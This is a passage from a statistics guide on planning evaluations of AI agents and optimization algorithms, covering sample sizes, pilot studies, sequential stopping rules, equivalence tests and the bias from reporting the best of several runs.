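The same reasoning applies when a system improves without any change to its weights. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked language models to write their own scaffold, or harness, for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model wrote a first version, saw how it did on five development games and revised it twice. Lehmann and Vahdati scored every version from 0 to 100 on 20 other games, rewarding the completion of levels in few moves. They ran each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times, producing 27 independent lineages.

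The unit of replication is the lineage because the claim is about what happens when models revise their own harnesses. The two revisions raised the score by an average of 2.80 points (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 7.35). Results varied widely even for the same model at the same effort setting. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's three lineages gained 33 points, while the other two lost 15 and 11.

Across all 27 lineages, the change had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so its average had a standard error of 11.92/√27, or 2.29 points. Multiplying by 2.80 gives a detectable change of 6.4 points, or 6.7 after allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is an estimate. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a true gain of three points.

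Lehmann and Vahdati scored each version once, so some of the spread came from luck in playing the games. To measure it, they tested one finished harness ten times and found a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If every harness varied by that much, luck in the scores before and after revision would contribute 2 × 3.99², or about 32, to the total variance of 142. Testing each version an unlimited number of times would reduce the variance to 110, but the detectable change would fall only to about 5.9 points.

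The paper describes this assumption as untested, and it matters a lot. If the standard deviation were eight points instead of 3.99, luck in play would account for 128 of the 142, and unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change to about 2.1. But eight is close to the most the data allow, since 8.4 would leave no real differences between lineages.

Adding lineages is more cost-effective than repeating tests, according to their estimates. Testing every version ten times would add about $145,000 and, if 3.99 is typical, would lower the detectable change only to about 6.0 points. An experiment with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total and could detect a three-point change.

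### What can a single training show?

One training run is enough to support a claim about the model it produced. If a company trains and sells one model, customers can compare it with other models using the methods for finished systems, and its developers can show that it beats their previous model. But the developers cannot tell from those results whether the new training method caused the improvement.

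In Wang's comparison of two training runs, the gap of 3.5 standard errors is strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other. But the five checkpoints averaged from each run share that run's random variation, so the comparison still includes only one training run of each kind.

Training each method once can support a claim about the methods only if σ_t is known from elsewhere. The difference between the two trainings must then exceed 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times σ_t to be significant. That is 12 points if σ_t is 4.4, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated, but only 0.6 points if it is 0.2. Taking σ_t from another study is risky because it varies so much between methods, even on the same model and benchmark.

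Researchers who cannot repeat a whole training run sometimes repeat only the end of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and completed the last 10% three times with different data. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This is a lower limit on the noise between full runs, because it leaves out any variation that arises in the first 90%.

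Another option is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about a trillion tokens in its largest experiments, so it trained most models once and used three seeds only for the configuration its conclusions relied on most. It compared the methods within each seed, which reduces noise if the same starting weights and data order help or hurt both methods. One measure, how well the model recalled text word for word, improved with two seeds and got worse with the third. Even an improvement with all three would have been weak evidence on its own, because three results agree in direction 25% of the time by chance.

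Training many variants once each and comparing them in groups is often more efficient than retraining each variant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with 15 independently trained models to study the effect of a second phase of training. They found a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), the only accuracy effect in their study that held up. If the standard deviation between trainings is 4.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points for two single models, but 2.3 points for a group of seven and a group of eight. Other differences between the variants add some noise.

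## How does a pilot study set the sample size, and may runs be added later?

All the sample-size formulas need variances, and these differ so much between systems and benchmarks that borrowing them from another study is risky. A pilot study, a small first experiment, estimates them for the systems at hand. Planning takes five steps:

1. Choose δ, the smallest difference that would change a decision.
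2. Run the pilot, with at least two runs per task. For a comparison, run both systems on the same tasks.
3. Estimate the variances.
4. Use the formulas to find N and R.
5. Simulate the planned experiment to check its power.

The first step depends on how large a difference must be to matter in practice. Campelo and Takahashi want experimenters to decide this before collecting any data, because a large enough experiment makes even trivial differences statistically significant. For a company that already uses one repair agent, δ might be the smallest gain that would justify the work of switching to another.

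### From pilot results to variances

Let x_ij be the score of run j on task i, and let x̄_i be the average of the R runs on that task. An unbiased estimate of the within-task variance (the hat marks an estimate) is

σ̂_w² = average over tasks of Σ_j (x_ij − x̄_i)²/(R − 1)

The divisor is R − 1 because the run scores lie closer to their own average than to the system's true expected score. This makes the squared deviations too small by a factor of (R − 1)/R.

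The between-task variance needs the same correction as ω² did. Each x̄_i still contains some luck, so the variance of the task averages overstates σ_b² by σ_w²/R on average. Subtracting the excess gives the unbiased estimate

σ̂_b² = (variance of the x̄_i across tasks) − σ̂_w²/R

With two pass/fail runs per task, σ̂_w² is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. Suppose the repair agent passes both runs on 23 of 100 tasks, one run on 22 and neither on 55, so σ̂_w² is 0.11. The variance of the task averages is 0.171, and subtracting 0.11/2 leaves 0.116 for σ̂_b². Without this subtraction, the estimate would be 47% too high.

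Suppose a new version of the agent also runs twice on each of these 100 tasks. It has about the same average score, and its runs also disagree on 22 tasks. On seven tasks, one version passes both runs and the other fails both. On 26 tasks, only one version has a mixed result, and on nine tasks both do. The difference between the versions' task averages has a variance of about (7 + 26/4)/100, or 0.135. Subtracting the run noise, (0.11 + 0.11)/2 = 0.11, gives an estimate of 0.025 for ω², the variance of the true differences.

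If δ is three points and the benchmark has 500 tasks, the paired formula gives seven runs of each version on each task. Using the uncorrected 0.135 as ω² would have suggested that no number of runs on 500 tasks is enough.

The developers can check this design by simulation. For each of 500 tasks, they draw a success rate for each version, using the estimated variances and an average difference of three points between versions. They then simulate seven runs of each version on each task and apply the test they intend to use. The share of significant results over 1,000 repetitions estimates the power, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Repeating the simulation with no true difference estimates the false-positive rate.

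Simulation can reveal problems that the formulas don't show. When Zhou and Wen simulated data resembling three of their models, the 95% interval for the fixed benchmark contained the true score in 94.5% of datasets for Gemini 3 Flash but only 91.3% for Qwen-Turbo. Qwen-Turbo's runs disagreed on very few problems, which probably made the estimate of its σ_w² less reliable.

### How far off can a pilot be?

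Suppose a pilot consists of k whole-benchmark scores drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let s be the standard deviation of those scores. Then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14, so the 95% interval for σ runs from √(4/11.14) to √(4/0.484) times s, or from 0.60 to 2.87 times s. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so it could be from 0.36 to 8.3 times the size calculated from s.

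| Runs in the pilot | True standard deviation ÷ estimate | Required sample ÷ planned sample | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 0.27 to 39 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.3 | 1.1 |

A pilot with five runs underestimates the variance 59% of the time, so a planner who uses its estimate unadjusted will usually plan too small an experiment. The safety factor in the last column corrects for this by raising the estimated variance to a value that is at least as large as the true variance in 80% of pilots. Multiplying the planned sample by this factor therefore gives the experiment at least its intended power 80% of the time, but usually makes it larger than necessary.

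Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of σ_w², because every task contributes, but they may still estimate ω² imprecisely. In the example with two versions of the agent, the estimate of ω² is the average of one value per task: 1 if one version passes both runs and the other fails both, −½ if each version passes one run and fails the other, and 0 otherwise. This average is again 0.07 − 0.045 = 0.025. The spread of the values gives a standard error of 0.030, which is larger than the estimate.

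The 95% interval for ω² therefore extends from zero to about 0.084. If ω² is zero, four runs per task would be enough. If it is above 0.057, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks would not give 80% power to detect a three-point difference. A better pilot would run both versions twice on all 500 tasks, which would cut the standard error to about 0.014. These runs can also count toward the main experiment.

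Zhou and Wen tested small pilots on real data by estimating each model's variance ceiling from a few runs on half of the problems and comparing it with the ceiling on the other half. The average error was 0.25 to 0.27 with two runs and 0.18 to 0.25 with three, depending on which runs served as the reference. It was still 0.16 with all five runs, because the two halves contained different problems. These errors are large relative to the median ceiling of 1.34. A rough pilot is still often enough to choose R, because designs near the best one are almost as good, but choosing N requires more precision.

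Planners can also recalculate the sample size partway through the main experiment, which statisticians call an internal pilot. For example, after half of the runs, they can estimate the variances again and adjust the total without looking at which system is ahead. This hardly changes the false-positive rate unless the first part is very small, because the adjustment does not depend on the difference between the systems.

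### Why not plan for the difference that the pilot found?

A pilot's estimate of the difference is too imprecise to use as δ in the formula. In the 100-task pilot, this estimate has a standard error of √(0.135/100), or 3.7 points. If the new version is truly three points better, the pilot could easily show a gain of seven points. The formula would then give a sample size of only 216 tasks with two runs each, and an experiment of that size has a 22% chance of detecting the true three-point gain. If the pilot instead showed a gain of one point, the formula would give about 10,600 tasks, and the developers would probably abandon a useful improvement.

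Developers usually continue only with changes that looked good in the pilot, and small studies exaggerate the effects selected from them, so the errors do not balance out. The smallest difference that matters does not have this bias because it does not come from the data.

### How Campelo and Takahashi choose tasks and runs

Campelo and Takahashi's method for comparing two optimization algorithms sets the number of runs separately on every task. If algorithm 1 runs n₁ times on a task and algorithm 2 runs n₂ times, the estimated difference between them has variance

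σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations between runs on that task. As in Neyman allocation, the best plan gives each algorithm runs in proportion to its standard deviation:

n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂

If one algorithm's scores have three times the standard deviation of the other's, it should get three times as many runs. This takes 20% fewer runs in total than an equal split for the same precision. In general, the ratio of algorithm 1's runs to algorithm 2's should be σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. When the difference is a percentage of algorithm 1's average, an error in that average also affects the denominator, so the ratio becomes (σ₁/σ₂)√(1 + φ²), where φ is the relative difference. A 38% difference raises the ratio by 7%.

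Nobody knows σ₁ and σ₂ in advance, so the method learns them as it goes:

1. Run both algorithms n₀ times on the task.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference, and stop if it is below a chosen threshold or if the total number of runs has reached a cap.
3. Otherwise, estimate the best ratio, run whichever algorithm has less than its share once more, and return to step 2.

Campelo and Takahashi suggest three or four initial runs (n₀) for bell-shaped results, about ten for other symmetric results and 20 to 30 for strongly skewed ones. The squared threshold should be at most a tenth of the total variance of the differences across tasks, so that run noise has little effect on the overall comparison.

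A power calculation for a paired t-test sets the number of tasks, with each task's estimated difference treated as one observation. If the smallest relevant difference is half a standard deviation, the formula based on the normal distribution gives 7.85/0.5², or 32 tasks, and the exact calculation with the t distribution gives 34. For results too irregular for a t-test, the recommended increase is 16% more tasks for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the ranks of the differences, and 57% more for the sign test, which counts only how many tasks each algorithm won.

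In their first example, they compared two versions of an evolutionary algorithm on 34 tasks drawn at random from 217. They set n₀ at 15, the threshold at five percentage points and the cap at 200 runs. On 15 tasks, both versions stopped after the minimum of 15 runs. On three others, the experiment reached the cap without quite meeting the threshold. In one family of tasks, the older version needed 40 to 71 runs and the newer one 15 or 16. The newer version reduced the error measure by 37.9% on average, with a 95% interval from 24.2% to 51.7%.

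That interval implies a standard deviation of about 39 points between tasks. Half a standard deviation is about 20 points, so the experiment had 80% power only for improvements of about 20 points or more. Without a pilot, a planner who sets δ in standard deviations does not know how many points of improvement it represents. The five-point threshold was stricter than the comparison needed, since its square is less than 2% of the variance between tasks. The extra runs made the results for individual tasks more accurate, which is one of the method's aims, but barely improved the accuracy of the overall average.

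The second example had a fixed set of 200 scheduling tasks, so Campelo and Takahashi calculated the power instead of the number of tasks. They expected to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. However, the algorithm's schedules were 36.1% shorter with one type of move than with that move removed, a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations. A handful of tasks would have been enough to detect it. Campelo and Takahashi list the fixed number of tasks as a limitation of their method and suggest sequential designs, which can stop early when a difference is large.

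### Thirty runs in ReasonBENCH

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies and 12 language models on six benchmarks, running each combination 30 times. They justified the 30 runs in two stages. First, they calculated that a t-test has at least a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference only if the standard deviation of scores between runs is at most 2.1 points. This limit depends on the number of runs in each group, which they do not state, but five runs per group give 2.1 points.

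In the second stage, they assumed a true standard deviation of four points and asked how many runs they would need to show that it exceeds 2.1. A one-sided chi-squared test needs nine runs for 80% power, but they chose 30 to allow for more demanding analyses.

Nine runs are therefore enough to show that a system is noisy, but showing that one system is better than another can take more. With a standard deviation of four points, detecting a five-point difference with 90% power takes 15 runs of each system. Thirty runs of each can detect a difference of 3.4 points. Assuming four points was also cautious for comparisons, since only ten model–benchmark pairs and nine strategy–benchmark pairs varied that much or more.

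Potatmitis and colleagues also checked how much their confidence intervals narrowed with more runs. For the models, the median width fell from about five points with three runs to 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30. These intervals cover only variation between runs on the same tasks. Each benchmark had only 50 to 109 tasks, so an interval that also covered other tasks of the same kind would be considerably wider.

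### What happens when an evaluator keeps checking?

Suppose the developers finish their planned runs, find a p-value of 0.08, add more runs and test again. If they would have stopped at a p-value below 0.05 the first time, they have had two chances to get a significant result by luck. The table shows how often at least one ordinary 5% test is significant when the two systems are equally good and the tests are equally spaced.

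| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 23%. Repeated tests on growing data give a lower rate because each test includes all the earlier results. But the rate keeps rising with more tests, and an evaluator with unlimited time would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally good systems. Campelo and Takahashi criticize earlier comparison methods in which evaluators added runs and tested again until they found a difference or reached a target power, without correcting for the repeated tests.

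Developers who have already looked at their results without a plan for adding runs can treat the first experiment as a pilot and test only new data. The second test then has its own 5% false-positive rate, but the developers should still report the first experiment. If the claim covers all tasks of the same kind, the new data must come from new tasks, because new runs on the old tasks would keep any luck in how those tasks were chosen.

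### Planning several looks in advance

Group-sequential designs, which statisticians developed mainly for clinical trials, allow a fixed number of looks at the data by raising the threshold for significance. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. For five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the thresholds in standard errors are as follows.

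| Share of the data collected | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

To keep 80% power, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample 23% larger than that of an experiment with a single test, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs one only 3% larger. Both designs often stop early, so if the true difference equals δ, they use about 20% less data on average than the single-test experiment. They save more when the difference is larger. With either design, Campelo and Takahashi's scheduling experiment would almost certainly have stopped at the first look, after 40 of its 200 tasks.

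O'Brien and Fleming's limits suit most evaluations better, because the final test is almost the same as an ordinary one and an evaluation that doesn't stop early needs few extra runs. Pocock's limits make sense when runs are expensive and a large difference is likely.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. In 95% of experiments, every interval in the series contains the true value. An evaluator can therefore check the results after every observation and stop at any time, for any reason.

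The guarantee comes from a result about gambling. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose two systems each run once on each new task, and a gambler bets on which system will win each disagreement. If the systems are equally good, every disagreement is a fair coin flip, so a game that doubles every winning stake is fair.

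One strategy is to divide all the money according to the record so far. If the new system has won w disagreements and lost l, the gambler puts a share (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) on the new system and the rest on the old one. Multiplying the results of all the bets gives the gambler's money:

2^(w+l) × w! × l!/(w + l + 1)!

The evaluator can announce a difference as soon as the gambler's money reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In the earlier example where a new method won eight disagreements and lost one, the formula gives only $5.69, although the ordinary test was significant with a p-value of 0.039. The gambler passes $20 at eight wins without a loss, or at 11 wins with one loss. An ordinary test with a fixed number of tasks needs only six straight wins. The confidence sequence comes from playing the same game against every possible win rate and keeping the rates against which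 the gambler has not yet reached $20.

Confidence sequences let an evaluator stop at any time, but their intervals are wider. For averages with a known variance, a common kind extends at least 3.03 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, so it needs at least 2.4 times as much data to reach the same width. An evaluator who can plan a few interim analyses in advance should use a group-sequential design and keep confidence sequences for open-ended monitoring, such as a leaderboard that adds tasks every week.

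### Racing many candidates

Racing, a tuning procedure that drops weak candidates early, also relies on testing after every task. Birattari, Stützle and colleagues introduced a version called F-Race in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics*. F-Race ranks the remaining candidates on each new task, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. It then uses the Friedman test to check whether some candidates rank consistently better than others. If so, it compares each candidate with the current best and drops those that are significantly worse.

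The test of F-Race used 256 settings of an ant-colony algorithm, a search method for problems such as finding the shortest route through several hundred cities. The budget of 1,280 runs was enough to try every setting on only five tasks. The test simulated 1,000 races with stored results from 400 tasks and compared F-Race with two races that used paired t-tests, one of them with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons).

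| Race | Average number of settings left | Tasks that each of these had run on |
|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| t-test, no correction | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| t-test, Bonferroni correction | 253.8 | 5 |

F-Race's winners did significantly better on new tasks than the winners of the other two races. They did not differ significantly from the winners of an exhaustive search, which took about 19,950 runs to test every setting on all the tasks F-Race had used. The simulations all reused the same 400 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate races would be.

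F-Race does not correct for testing after every task, so it will sometimes drop a good setting by chance. This risk is reasonable for tuning, because the setting that wins instead is usually about as good. Races with the Bonferroni correction avoided such mistakes but used up the budget after eliminating at most a few settings. A race can therefore help choose a winner, but its results do not show how much better the winner is than the other settings. Birattari and colleagues measured that on tasks not used in the race, and anyone who wants to publish the winner's score should do the same.

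### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also add runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough. This is much safer than stopping when the result becomes significant, because the interval's width depends on the spread of the scores, so a lucky lead does not trigger a stop. If scores follow a bell curve, the final average is unbiased. A 95% interval still misses the true value slightly more than 5% of the time, because sampling tends to end when the measured spread happens to be small. Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved in 1965 that this excess disappears as the target width shrinks. In practice, a generous minimum number of runs keeps it small.

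Scores from pass/fail runs on a single task can still be biased, as they were when the first five runs were used to decide how many more to add. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time and the evaluator stops once the Wilson interval is at most 20 points wide, there is a 19% chance that the first 16 runs all pass and the evaluator stops with a score of 100%. The interval, from 81% to 100%, still contains the true rate.

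Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, turns this idea into a procedure for testing language models on software engineering. The evaluator chooses a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget, then adds one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. The procedure uses Wilson intervals for pass/fail results, and t intervals or the bootstrap for other scores.

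In his example, two models ran on all 164 HumanEval tasks at a temperature of 2.0, which he chose to exaggerate the variation. The minimum was 30 runs, and the target width was one percentage point.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Runs per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.4% | 1.1 points | 30 | 92.9% to 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 67 | 81.9% to 82.9% |

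The square-root law predicts nearly the same numbers of runs. An interval one point wide requires (2 × 1.96 × σ/1)² runs, which is 19 for Gemini and 64 for Qwen at the observed standard deviations. Gemini was run 30 times only because that was the minimum. The procedure therefore sets the number of runs as a good pilot would, without a separate planning stage.

Ortin does not report how often the intervals contain the true score when sampling stops this way, but with at least 30 runs the error should be small. The choice of target matters more. The models differed by 11 points, so three runs of each would almost certainly have shown which was better, and the other 91 runs only made the score estimates more precise. The intervals also apply only to these 164 tasks. For similar programming tasks in general, the same figures imply that Gemini's score is uncertain by about ±3.2 points, compared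 with ±0.4 in the table, and more runs would not help.

### Stopping when the scores look symmetric

Eftimov and Korošec (2025) proposed a different stopping rule for optimization algorithms. After some initial runs on a task, their method sets aside outliers and calculates the skewness of the remaining results, a measure of how lopsided they are. If the skewness is close to zero, it stops; otherwise, it adds a run and checks again. They tested the method on 5.7 million runs of 115 algorithms and settings, and reported that its estimates were accurate in 82% to 95% of cases with about half the usual number of runs.

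Symmetry is a poor guide to precision, though, because a symmetric distribution can still be very noisy. Skewness is also hard to measure from a few runs. A normal distribution has no skewness, but the sample skewness of ten results drawn from one has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The skewness thresholds in *Adaptive Estimation of the Number of Algorithm Runs in Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the public archive of the study's data and code, range from 0.05 to 0.2. Ten such results would meet the strictest threshold about 7% of the time and the loosest about 27% of the time, so chance largely decides when the method stops.

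The reported accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the method's runs came from the same set of 50 runs that served as the reference for each case. According to the archive, the check for inaccurate estimates used bootstrapped confidence intervals. If an estimate counts as accurate when it falls within the 95% interval from all 50 runs, then always stopping after 25 runs, without looking at the results, would be accurate about 95% of the time and save half of the runs. Comparing the method with this fixed rule would show whether the symmetry check adds anything.

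The errors can be detected only after all 50 runs are complete, when it is too late to add the missing runs. In *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov (2026) tried to predict the errors sooner. They trained classifiers on 23 features of the results so far, such as their average, spread and skewness, for 132 combinations of algorithm, outlier rule and skewness threshold. They counted a classifier as usable if it caught more than 80% of the unreliable estimates and did reasonably well on the reliable ones.

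Gjorgjieva and colleagues found a usable classifier for only 64 of the 132 combinations. Even this may be optimistic, because they tried five types of classifier on each combination and counted a success if any passed. Each test set had about 72 cases, and in the results the paper details, only around ten of these were unreliable. If a classifier catches eight of ten unreliable cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. The classifiers also need training data from the same algorithm, with all 50 runs on many tasks, so they can save runs only for someone who has already run a large experiment. The researchers plan to combine data from several algorithms. Until that works, an evaluator who wants to stop early is better off setting a target width for the confidence interval, which measures precision directly and needs no training data.

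## What goes wrong when an evaluation is too small or compares many systems?

A small evaluation misses most real improvements and exaggerates the ones it finds. Suppose a new version of a system is better than the old one by one standard error. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, so an improvement that passes the test looks at least 1.96 times as large as it really is.

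The average exaggeration is larger still. Measured in standard errors, the estimated difference follows a bell curve centered on 1. It exceeds 1.96 with probability 16.85% and falls below −1.96 with probability 0.15%, so the power is 17%. The estimates above 1.96 have an average of

1 + φ(0.96)/0.1685 = 2.49

where φ(0.96) = 0.2516 is the height of the standard bell curve 0.96 standard deviations from its center. The rare significant results in the wrong direction hardly change this figure, so significant estimates are about 2.5 times too large on average.

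In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. The table applies their definitions to four levels of power.

| True difference (standard errors) | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 4.5% |
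| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 times | about 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.12 times | almost none |

With 100 tasks for each version, the repair agent's developers had 14% power to detect a true gain of six points. If they found a significant difference, it would be about 17 points on average, nearly three times the true gain.

Even a few thousand observations can be too few if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, and other research on births suggests that any true difference is well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

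Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, considers Type S errors conceptually incoherent and prefers to teach critical effect sizes. The critical effect size is the smallest observed difference that would be significant, which is 14 points for the repair agent. Gelman replies that his calculations are useful wherever people select results by their significance. The disagreement matters little for planning an evaluation, because the critical effect size alone shows that a true six-point gain can be significant in this design only if it is measured as 14 points or more.

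### How common are underpowered comparisons?

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Dallas Card and colleagues estimated the statistical power of published language-processing experiments. They collected accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They used how often strong models disagreed to estimate the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test could detect with 80% power.

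| Test | Examples | Detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models. In machine translation, a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Evaluations that used human ratings often had less power. The most common design at a major 2019 conference had three people rate each of 100 items. Given how much raters disagreed in most of the available datasets, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

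More recent audits show that many papers still leave out the information needed to judge their results. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmark papers published from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 46 of 101 studies used significance tests and that the most common number of replications was one.

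Significance testing has become more common in at least one area. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of methods that balance a dataset by creating artificial examples of rare categories. The share of studies without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. But only 24 of the 71 studies give standard deviations, so readers of the others usually cannot tell whether chance alone could explain the lead of the best score in a table.

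*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined nine papers on agent evolution, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, notes or scaffold and keeps the changes that score higher. Across 171 results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over several runs of the method.

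Zeng and colleagues then measured the noise by repeating seven such methods a total of 1,030 times. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points with 80% power would take about five repetitions of each method on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one repetition each, the best of four methods scored highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess.

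The standard deviation of a single result there was about 4.1 points, so chance alone gives the difference between two results a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A true lead of 3.4 points would be significant only 9% of the time, and in those cases the measured lead would average 14 points. Most of this noise came from scoring the finished agents on only 53 tasks. Scoring each agent many times would reduce the number of repetitions from 23 to about three. More scoring would probably have helped much less in the experiment with self-written harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

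### How can an evaluator show that two systems perform alike?

As the wide interval for the two versions of the repair agent showed, a non-significant result is not proof that two systems are equal. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, before collecting data. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, check whether the difference is above −m and below m. Both succeed if

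|estimated difference| < m − 1.645 × standard error

which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two limits, so only one of the tests can give a false positive.

If the systems truly are equal, the estimate can still miss the target range on either side. For 80% power, each side may have a 10% chance of failure, so m − 1.645 standard errors must equal 1.28 standard errors. With n observations of the difference, each with variance V, this gives

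n = (1.645 + 1.28)² V/m² ≈ 8.6 V/m²

Showing that two equal systems differ by less than three points takes about 9% more data than detecting a three-point difference. If the systems actually differ by 1.5 points, showing that the difference is less than three points takes nearly three times as much data as when they are equal.

For the two repair agents with a correlation of 0.9 between their success rates, a three-point margin requires about 2,360 shared tasks with one run each, or 430 with ten runs each. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would be enough with ten runs each. With one run each, those tasks could support only a claim that the agents are within 6.5 points of each other.

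*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies this reasoning to training methods. It reexamines a comparison of two ways to train an image classifier that also detects unfamiliar images. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the margin of 0.01, but each method had only two trained models.

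The standard deviation between trainings was about 0.008, so the difference between the two methods' averages, each over two trainings, also had a standard error of 0.008. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 0.013, which already exceeds the margin. The test could succeed only if the four models happened to vary less than trainings usually do, which had a probability of about 3%. Even if the methods were exactly equal, 80% power would require 12 trainings of each method. That number is very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only four models, and its approximate 95% interval is 4 to 3,542 trainings.

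Claims of equal performance are common for compressed language models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none had a margin declared in advance or came with the per-task results a reader would need to run the test.

In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school mathematics problems, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing the two versions score within two points of each other would require 2,730 problems. That calculation uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 in the formula, so 2,730 problems would give only about 60% power. Reaching 80% power would require about 3,780.

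Two systems with the same average score can also succeed on different tasks. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different tasks right.

### What happens when someone reports the best of several runs?

Suppose developers run an unchanged agent ten times on the whole benchmark and report the highest score. If each run has probability F(x) of scoring below x, the best of k independent runs scores below x with probability F(x)ᵏ, because all k runs must score below x. The best score therefore tends to rise as k grows. The table shows how far the average best score lies above the agent's expected score when scores follow a bell curve, with an example for an agent whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks.

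| Whole-benchmark runs | Best score above the mean (standard deviations) | Best score above the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Choosing the best of ten runs adds 2.3 points, as much as many published gains, without any improvement to the agent. If a competitor with an identical agent reports a single run, the best of ten will beat it 91% of the time (10/11). Choosing the best run also favors unreliable systems, because a system with twice the standard deviation gains twice as much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing a run after seeing the results.

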